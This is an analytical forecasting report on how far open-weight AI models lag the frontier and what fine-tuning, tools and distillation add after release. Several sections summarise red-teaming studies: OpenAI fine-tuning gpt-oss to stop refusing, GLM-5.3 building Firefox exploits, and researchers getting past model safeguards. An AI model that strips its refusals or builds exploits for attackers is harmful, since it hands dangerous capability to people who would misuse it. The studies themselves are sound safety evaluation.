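With open release, the group doesn't have to train a model. It waits only for the lag, which is about four months for general ability on Epoch AI's measure. Waiting for training to get cheaper would take 20 months at Ho's central rate, so a company that publishes its weights can bring access forward by well over a year. Cheaper training still matters, because somebody has to be able to afford to train the published model, but for most people the decision to release matters more.

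The group also has to pay to run the model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, so a model that needs a rack of rented servers at its release soon costs much less to run.

### What sets the lag

Developers of open-weight models have far less compute than the leading laboratories. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). The waiting-time formula gives a rough estimate of the lag this should produce. The compute in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. If the followers' compute grows as fast and software becomes ten times more efficient each year, their effective compute grows fiftyfold a year. They would then reach the current level of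 a leader with ten times their compute in ln(10)/ln(50) years, or about seven months.

The formula can explain the lag of 8 to 10 months that researchers found on private benchmarks. But a lag of 3 or 4 months is shorter than it predicts, even at the top of Ho's range for software. If those shorter estimates are right, the followers must be getting help from a source the formula leaves out.

Later developers catch up partly by learning from what leaders have done. Once OpenAI had shown that a model could learn to reason at length, several developers built their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Cloutier and colleagues see a cycle in which one laboratory finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap until the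 next jump. A forecaster will therefore measure a much longer lag just after a jump than just before the next one.

Ho doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. The leading laboratories can copy the followers too, especially when the followers publish everything.

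Researchers carry methods with them when they change jobs, but these moves don't clearly favour the followers either. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, which is about half as much even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Distillation is the most convincing source of extra help because it favours developers who are behind. Ho estimates that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to transfer much of its reasoning ability, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Google has made a similar complaint. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that someone sent Google's Gemini model more than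 100,000 prompts to learn how it works.

Distillation has limits, though. The student model has to be large enough. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use. And a developer that wants a model to reason well across many kinds of tasks probably still has to train it by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute.

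Ho guesses that distillation makes up for several-fold less compute but not for ten times less. This fits fairly well with the rates used above, at which a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of a little under fourfold, so the followers would have to make up a factor of about 2.7 by copying and distillation. Ho calls the evidence patchy because it comes from a few cases that measured different savings.

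The leading laboratories could make distillation less effective by limiting their best models to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Followers would then have only weaker models to distill. The measured lag might not change, because it covers only publicly released models, but the true gap would grow.

### Chips

The compute gap may widen. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion, and finds that the company's spending grows fourfold a year. Chinese developers cannot easily match this, because American export controls restrict the chips they can buy. Many have instead rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

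A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this route by requiring a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access…*, November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely.

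Longer intervals between releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last, because an open-weight model falls another month behind every month until its successor is released. A developer that starts each cycle three months behind is six months behind on average if it releases every six months, and nine if it releases every twelve. With less compute, it would probably also start each cycle further behind.

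But the effect on open-weight models as a whole could be smaller. Other developers may release models in the meantime, and the rule doesn't restrict Amazon, whose Ergo was about six months behind in December. The estimate is also secondhand, and it comes from a company that benefits if Washington believes the rule is too harsh or if investors believe the company has a good excuse. It's too early to see any effect in the measurements.

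### Reasons to publish or withhold

A developer with enough chips may still keep its weights private, and several have changed their minds about whether to release them. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models protect privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and let Meta benefit from outsiders' improvements. Epoch AI reports that by April 2026 Meta was moving towards closed models, with a promise to "eventually" offer open versions. Alibaba also showed signs of releasing less. Baidu became more open and published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason.

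Open release currently has broad support. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes an open letter in its favour from Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and over a hundred other companies. Some of them have an obvious commercial interest, as Nvidia sells chips for running models and Amazon rents out servers. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities".

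Alexander doesn't expect this to last. He thinks governments rarely act against a danger in advance but react strongly once it has done some damage, so a few large hacks or a small AI-assisted poisoning would lead to a ban on open-weight models. He would be shocked if no ban came. His prediction is a guess about politics, and a ban in one country would not stop releases in another.

If every developer near the frontier stopped publishing, the lag would grow by a month each month, and groups with small budgets would again have to wait until they could afford to train their own models. Forecasters should therefore estimate the wait separately for a future in which releases continue and one in which they stop. Suppose the wait is four months if releases continue and 20 months if they stop, and there is a one in four chance that they stop. The average is eight months, although the wait would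 be eight months in neither case.

### The acceleration argument

The best defence of laboratory-centred forecasts is that open-weight models are only a few months behind, but a few months could soon cover much more progress than they do now. If AI systems take over most AI research and make it ten times faster, the leading laboratories will make as much progress in four months as they used to make in 40. In August 2023, 40 months before December 2026, GPT-4 was the best model anyone could use. On this view, an open-weight model four months behind during an intelligence explosion would compete with the laboratories' models about as well as GPT-4 competes with the best models of today.

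The 40-month figure is based on an assumption about how fast open-weight developers progress. If they are four months behind when the leaders' research becomes ten times faster, the gap a year later depends on whether and when they speed up too.

| What open-weight developers do | Gap after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Lag in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| Become ten times faster at the same moment as the leaders | 4 | 0.4 |
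| Become ten times faster four months later | 40 | 4 |
| Become five times faster at the same moment | 64 | 6.4 |
| Never become faster | 112 | 11.2 |

The second row shows the usual version of the argument, in which open-weight developers automate their research as soon as their models are as good as those the leaders started with. The defence is much stronger than a four-month lag suggests if they can't do this, and it fails if they can use the same tools as the leaders from the start.

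### Kokotajlo and Dickson

The comments under Dickson's *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* debate this point. Dickson's later post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, identifies Kokotajlo as the writer of the longest reply, which relies on an "army of superintelligences" with access to American intelligence data to stop terrorists or limit the damage. It is less certain who wrote a shorter comment saying that a year in an intelligence explosion "means irrelevance".

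Dickson answered the shorter comment by asking for evidence. He said he had read widely and found no serious attempt, empirical or theoretical, to justify the claim, and he asked what would make a dangerous model irrelevant. The person who replied referred to the takeoff speed "we describe in AI 2027", and so presumably helped write the scenario. They said that irrelevance followed naturally from that speed, and cited the scenario's own research. They had no survey to offer and would not have trusted one, because hardly anyone has thought seriously about the subject.

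The reply clarifies the argument but also narrows it. The conclusion that open models won't matter depends on the assumed speed, so anyone who doubts that speed has no separate reason to accept the conclusion.

In his later post, Dickson objected to Kokotajlo's army on two grounds. First, he thought it would have to monitor most users of open models worldwide by about 2028. AI 2027 mentions no such surveillance system, and Dickson doubted that any single country could impose one, even with the technology. Second, he thought the dangers were arriving before the defences, because leading models already gave some help with biological weapons in February 2026, when no superintelligent defenders existed.

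The first objection only partly succeeds, because Kokotajlo also expected defenders to limit the damage, which might not require monitoring anyone. Pilz and colleagues point out that a laboratory with a better model can find software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them. But they add that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, so even a much better model might not find a cure in time. The second objection is stronger. Even if Kokotajlo is right about 2028, a harm that needs only the abilities of an early model can occur before the explosion starts.

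### Whether research will speed up tenfold

*AI 2027* gets to a fast intelligence explosion by compounding small gains. Alexander recounts in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the team asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers but no extra compute, and most said somewhat faster. The researchers did not predict a tenfold speed-up, but *AI 2027* assumes that each gain helps produce the next, which leads to superintelligence in about a year.

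Whether gains compound in this way depends on how much software progress extra research effort produces, which economists express as a number. If the number is above 1, each improvement in the AI systems doing the research leads to a larger one and progress accelerates, while below 1 the process dies out. Epoch AI reports estimates on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error.

Ho adds that two recent findings have opposite effects on the likelihood of an explosion. Some calculations assumed that software improves only threefold a year, and a higher rate makes an explosion more likely. But if the largest gains appear only in larger training runs, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips will soon run short of improvements.

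The rate of software progress also affects how quickly others can follow. If research speeds up tenfold and the new methods leak, a group that would have waited two years to train its own model waits about ten weeks. A defender who expects very fast software progress must therefore assume that the laboratories can keep their methods secret, but secrecy did not prevent others from copying o1.

A report by Phil Trammell, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, identifies another possible constraint. Millions of virtual researchers may not help much if nobody can divide the work among them and combine the results. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* objects that AI 2027 gives too much weight to technical skill, and says competition between companies was probably the main driver of progress in 2025.

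There is also evidence of acceleration. In a study of the code for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, from the same Epoch AI list, the share of working days on which contributors merged code that represented a very large amount of effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This is one kind of output on one project, and writing code is only part of research. Ho judged in April 2026 that the advantage laboratories get from running their own models was noticeable at most, but would probably become much larger within a few years.

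A tenfold speed-up is therefore a serious possibility, and a forecaster can reasonably build a scenario on it. But it is too uncertain to justify leaving open models out of a forecast that is also meant to hold without it.

### Whether open developers would speed up too

Open-weight developers can already use AI in their own research, by running the best open-weight models without limits and paying for closed ones like any other customer. If the leading laboratories automate their research with models they have released, open-weight developers can buy access to those models too.

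However, they would have fewer chips to run it on. An automated researcher needs compute both to think and to test its ideas. Pilz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that large developers might use more and better automated workers to improve their efficiency and extend their lead. Epoch AI makes the same point about Chinese and open-weight developers, and adds that the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

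The laboratories might also stop selling their best models. Alexander expects them to release few new ones during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather use their chips to speed up their own progress. Followers would then lose access to the best models for both assistance and distillation. This makes the first row of the table unlikely in a full intelligence explosion. The second row is possible if a few well-funded developers have enough compute, and the last two are more likely if chip controls hold.

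The many other people who download weights would not keep up at all. Alexander observes that the owner of an open-weight model can use it but can't improve on it as a frontier laboratory could. He considers this safer than the world he feared in 2016, when he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. Fine-tuning lets people change a model, but a hobbyist who adapts one for a new task doesn't join the race to superintelligence.

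### How large the unreleased lead is

AI laboratories sometimes keep models to themselves for months before releasing them, as OpenAI did with o3. If the best unreleased model is four months ahead of the best released one, and open-weight models are four months behind the best released one, the full lag is eight months. If progress became ten times faster, an eight-month lag would be equivalent to 80 months of progress at the old pace. Outsiders can't check the full lag, because the few known release delays come from models that the laboratories chose to announce.

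A lead in unreleased models helps a laboratory compete, but it may do little for the public. Alexander hopes the closed laboratories will use their lead to warn everyone else, which requires them to discover the danger and disclose it. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss dangerous abilities without thorough testing, and they recommend that governments set up ways for large developers to share what they find. If a laboratory keeps a dangerous discovery secret for four months, everyone outside it has four months less to prepare.

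### Forecasts the defence protects

The defence works well for forecasts of the frontier. A forecast of when the first superintelligent system will appear, or whether its developer will be able to control it, loses little by leaving out open-weight models. The defence also works for forecasts of who wins a contest for power during an intelligence explosion, if the followers speed up late or not at all. AI 2027's main story is of this kind.

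This argument doesn't justify ignoring diffusion in forecasts for the years before an intelligence explosion, or for a future without one. In those cases, models four months behind the best are nearly as good, so forecasts of prices, jobs and ordinary crime have to allow for their wide availability. Forecasts also have to account for diffusion when they cover any harm that requires only a fixed level of ability and that better models can't prevent.

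The defence is also weak in the more hopeful of AI 2027's two endings, where the leading laboratory slows down to make its systems safer. Dickson points out in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* that this would give everyone else more time with dangerous open models before any superintelligent defender arrived. If the leaders slow down and the followers don't, the lag shrinks. A forecaster who recommends a slowdown therefore has more need to discuss open-weight models than one who expects a race.

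## Experiments on what fine-tuning and tools add after release

A lag measured from release scores leaves out any improvement made after a model's weights come out. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, give it tools or build a better scaffold around it, and its abilities may keep improving for months. If they improve enough, an open-weight model could reach a capability earlier than a forecaster would expect from its release scores.

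### Gains measured in training compute

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, because five extra points in algebra may be worth more or less than five extra points in history. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore converted each improvement into training compute. If a new tool raises a model's score on a test, the compute-equivalent gain is the training compute the developer would have needed to reach the higher score without the tool, divided by the compute actually used to train the model. A gain of 5 means that the tool helped as much on that test as using five times the training compute would have.

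Davidson and colleagues used other people's published results rather than running their own experiments. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and about 20 times the training compute, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute at least 20-fold.

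| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
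| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains were above 5, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, and 1% of that is $500,000.

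If effective compute at the frontier grows fiftyfold a year, as in the earlier estimate of what sets the lag, a fivefold gain is worth ln(5)/ln(50) years, or about five months of progress, and a twentyfold gain is worth about nine months. Each gain applies only to the tests on which it was measured, and the InstructGPT row shows how much a gain can vary between tests, so these figures don't show that a cheap fine-tune could cancel the whole lag in general ability. Developers have also adopted many of these techniques. For example, users could add step-by-step reasoning in 2022, but the leading models of 2025 had already learned it in training.

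### Reasoning models for a few thousand dollars

After OpenAI released o1-preview, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to get similar results. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 hard questions, each with a chain of reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which cost a few tens of dollars to rent. They also had software add the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning. This made it reason for longer, and it often found its own mistake.

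| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B, after | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

On AIME, which has 30 problems, the model went from 8 correct answers to 17 and overtook o1-preview. On science questions it improved by about 11 points but was still almost 14 points behind o1-preview. Adding the word "Wait" accounted for only two of the nine extra correct answers on AIME, and adding it too often sent the model into loops.

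The rental cost leaves out most of the work. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, had Gemini answer them, used two Qwen models to discard the easy ones, and had Claude grade the attempts. Choosing 1,000 questions in simpler ways lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average. The project also relied on Alibaba's pretraining and Google's reasoning model, both of which cost far more than the fine-tuning.

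Luo, Tan and colleagues spent about $4,500 training DeepScaleR. They started with a 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it further by trial and error on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Its AIME score rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. They reported that it had passed o1-preview, which they put at 40.0%, but Muennighoff and colleagues put o1-preview at 44.6%. Both gaps between the models are smaller than one problem in thirty. Luo and colleagues reported results only for mathematics, so their scores don't show how the training affected the model's other abilities. They also estimated that repeating R1's own training method on a model this small would have taken at least 70,000 chip-hours instead of 3,800.

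Longer reasoning helps most when a model can check its own work, as it can in algebra, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including open-weight ones made to reason longer by adding "Wait" up to 12 times, and found that longer reasoning was not yet effective for tasks that depend on factual knowledge.

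R1 had already matched o1-preview at competition mathematics, so neither fine-tune changed the date on which open-weight models reached that level. But R1 has 671 billion weights and needs a server, while DeepScaleR has 1.5 billion and runs on an ordinary laptop. DeepScaleR therefore gave far more people access to something close to o1-preview's ability in mathematics.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

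Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with a skilled team and a compute budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's internal training system, they first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. They then made one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

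The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

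The hacking version's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and in simulated networks every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on a stronger model's solutions and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next actions, but no such method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge. That many attempts would be feasible for an attacker searching through code offline, but not for one trying to stay unnoticed in a live network. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early, which training on hacking problems did little to fix.

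OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it would give novices significant help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach this level in biology or the equivalent level in hacking. OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so in this case a large fine-tuning budget did not bring the open-weight model up to the level of the leading closed models.

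The comparison with other open-weight models is less informative because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss. They acknowledge that this underestimates what DeepSeek's, Moonshot's and Alibaba's models could do in the worst case. If they had fine-tuned those models too, gpt-oss would probably have added even less to what a determined attacker could already get, which strengthens their main conclusion. But the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the other models could have become.

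OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer. Even an impartial team might not have found the upper limit of what the model could do. OpenAI had better training software than almost any outsider, so most people would probably do worse. But its hacking data contained no newly discovered flaws in real software, and its scaffolds were simple. A large community can try many more variations, keep the ones that work and use techniques that nobody had invented in August 2025. The experiment gives a good estimate of what one wealthy attacker could have done with gpt-oss at its release, but it is a weaker guide to what people will get out of the same weights in 2027.

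Results from a later Chinese model suggest that specialised training can improve hacking ability more than OpenAI found. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the model two months after releasing GLM-5.2, with a score of 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities. That put it ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it trailed both at building exploits. Z.ai may have changed other things between the two models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the practice. The results still show that a developer can greatly improve a model's hacking ability in a couple of months, and another company with enough chips could have tried the same on the published weights of GLM-5.2.

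### Tools and scaffolds

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment tested what GLM-5.3 could do with careful preparation. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model up to 48 hours to build an attack, using only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, once in 12 hours. Simply opening the resulting web page would have let it steal a file from the visitor's computer.

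The price of about $1,000 per version covers only the attack. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. They spent a similar amount on Google Chrome without producing a working attack, though they think better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks may cost more.

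The summary of the GLM-5.3 experiment gives no results for a simpler setup or for other models. The experiment therefore shows what GLM-5.3 can do after $100,000 of preparation, but not how much the preparation added.

A closed model could already do this kind of work. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) covered the result on 8 June, more than two months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Once those weights were public, Anthropic could no longer decide who had the capability. The success rates aren't comparable, since Anthropic tested one patch at a time and Ament and colleagues let the model use any of the fixes available for a version.

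Better tools help closed models as well. CAISI tends to get lower scores than other testers on a public programming test that it gave to both closed and open-weight models. It thinks this is probably because its instructions, scaffolds and token limits differ from theirs. If a tester gives an open-weight model excellent tools and a closed model ordinary ones, the result reflects the tools as much as the models. Davidson and colleagues also found that many techniques became effective only once a model was large enough, so the strongest models may benefit most.

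An improvement on one task may also add little to a longer piece of work. If a model has a 70% chance of completing each step of a ten-step attack, it will complete all ten about 2.8% of the time. A tool that makes one step certain raises this only to about 4%. The security firm Irregular found something similar in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.2 was roughly level overall with closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6, but it solved nothing in a set of long, multi-step attacks. It often explored the target or got through an early stage, then failed to follow up.

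### Refusals and missing knowledge

Many of the changes people make to a model after release affect its willingness to help. The published version of gpt-oss scored zero on a written test about biological threats because it refused to answer. With its refusals removed, the same model beat the human experts' score, so a forecaster who treated the zero as a measure of ability would have badly underestimated it.

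Some models need little alteration before they will help with harmful tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given by the safety non-profit SaferAI, which covered hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers added well-known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build exploits and stated no malicious purpose. The SaferAI and CAISI results are compatible if the model responds mainly to the stated purpose of a request, which an attacker can leave out.

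Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, still overcame them easily in tests. Ament and colleagues never triggered any safeguards, even though they used the model through commercial services, including Z.ai's own.

A developer could instead prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining data. In the last stage of training, a less strict version used a small language model to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than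 1% of the compute used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests but much worse on biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. On a version of the test that hid the answer options, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the best of the older safeguards they tested.

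When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well, so a search tool could make up for much of what they lacked. Adding another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, prevented the models from using the passage. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right passage may not need the model.

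This is promising evidence from small models. The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined could use thousands of times as much computing. Partial filtering may also achieve little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data it had not reduced in this way. Filtering out hacking knowledge would probably be harder, because much of it is also useful for ordinary programming.

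### When a date should move

None of these experiments is a reason to expect frontier capabilities sooner, because the leading laboratories can apply the same techniques to stronger models, and usually do so before release.

Gains after release matter more for forecasts of when open-weight models will reach a given level. How far these gains should move the date seems to depend on how much training the developer left undone. Alibaba had not taught Qwen2.5 to reason at length, and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised its AIME score by about 23 points, even without the "Wait" device. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in reasoning and using tools, and a far larger effort barely improved its hacking. The models and tasks differ, but the pattern makes sense, because easy gains should be largest just after somebody discovers a new method, when many existing models have yet to benefit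 from it.

At other times, a new release may matter more than anything people add to the previous one. In August 2025, even the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss scored zero in OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Ten months later, GLM-5.2, as released, got more than a third of the way through AISI's 32-step attack. The two tests differ, but fine-tuning would have had to improve an older model a great deal to match that result.

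Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer for dangerous capabilities by introducing protections before a model reaches the level they consider hazardous. A forecaster can leave a similar margin when predicting dates by treating a model's score at release as the bottom of a range. On a narrow task that a new technique suits well, the top of the range might be several months of progress higher. Estimates of who has the capability usually need a bigger correction, because removing refusals or shrinking a model can make the capability available to many new users even when the best score stays the same.

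The correction to dates would become much larger if companies stopped publishing weights. Fine-tuning and better tools would then be the main way for open-weight models to improve, and a model's score from release day could be years out of date.

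## What people build and use with open models

In August 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, held 2.96 million models, half a million more than in January. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 total downloads each, while 1.5%, or about 44,000 models, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The number of models is therefore a poor measure of how far AI capabilities have spread. Better evidence comes from which models people adapt and run, and what they pay for.

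### How researchers trace derivative models

Someone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can tag it with its parent model and the method used to adapt it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the tags of 1.86 million models to build family trees. One version of IBM's Granite model, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tuned models, only two of which had children of their own. Some lineages in the data were almost 40 generations long.

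The tags also show that about 15% of derivatives carried a different licence from their parent, and the changes tended to be towards looser terms. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms, which forbid uses such as sexual chatbots. When people replace it, they most often choose the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, neither of which has such conditions. Derivatives' descriptions were also about half as long as their parents'. A developer's conditions and warnings tend to disappear as people adapt a model, so a forecaster shouldn't count on them as a safeguard.

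This method misses every derivative whose uploader left out the tag, and every private one. In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool, confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, but only after a user noticed Kimi's name in the model's internal label.

Most new public derivatives are built on Qwen models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models and counted only derivatives with more than five downloads, excluding copies that people had merely converted to run on their own computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta's models fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

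Counts of Qwen derivatives vary by source. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Constellation Research reported that Hugging Face's count had reached 151,448 by August, with about 200 new derivatives a day. That month, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000.

### Downloads by country and developer

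*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. It uses internal download records from Hugging Face, where several of the researchers work, and counts at most one download per user per day. Most of its comparisons also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because old software keeps fetching old models automatically. For example, one popular program for running models downloads a small Meta model whenever its developers test their code.

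Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads. Then Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion, and thousands of people began publishing adaptations of it. The share of models from companies of all kinds fell from about 69% to 37% in 2025, while the share from individuals rose from 17% to 39%.

Much of what individuals and online groups publish is someone else's model in a more convenient form. Three groups that specialise in compressing models or converting them to run on particular software accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. They help capabilities spread from people with servers to people with laptops, but their popularity doesn't mean that outsiders have learned to train strong models.

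The national shares also depend on the method. The Decoder published a table from the same research project with quite different figures.

| Origin of the model | Share in Longpre and colleagues' paper | Share in The Decoder's table for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 17.1% | 44.2% |
| United States | 15.8% | 27.9% |
| Individual users | 33.8% | 13.9% |
| International or online groups | 23.8% | 7.2% |

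China's 44.2% represents 2.7 billion downloads, so the table covers about 6.1 billion, nearly three times as many as the paper counted in five years. The table therefore probably includes repeat downloads. It may also count converted copies as downloads of the original developer's model, which would explain why individuals and online groups have a much smaller share than in the paper. China is ahead of the United States in both counts, but only the paper's suggests that individuals and online groups dominate the ecosystem.

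China's lead has since grown. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025 and led by 1.15 billion to 723 million in March 2026. In February 2026 people downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times, more than twice the combined total for the next eight large developers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among 2026 research papers on language models, 44% of those that used a single model family chose an open-weight one, and half of that group chose Qwen.

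### What a download count misses

Download counts overstate use when machines fetch the same model repeatedly, which mostly affects small models. They understate use when a company downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers, or when people get the model from another site, such as China's ModelScope.

More importantly for forecasts, most downloads are of models far from the frontier. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, about one seven-thousandth as many as Kimi K3. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai together. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects sexual images, presumably so that websites can remove them, which is useful but not relevant to scenarios about superintelligence.

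Lambert and Brand partly correct for this by comparing each model's downloads with what is typical for its size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had about 17 to 20 times the typical downloads for large models of their age, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had fewer than is typical. China's wide lead in total downloads thus comes largely from small models, and American companies were doing well among large ones.

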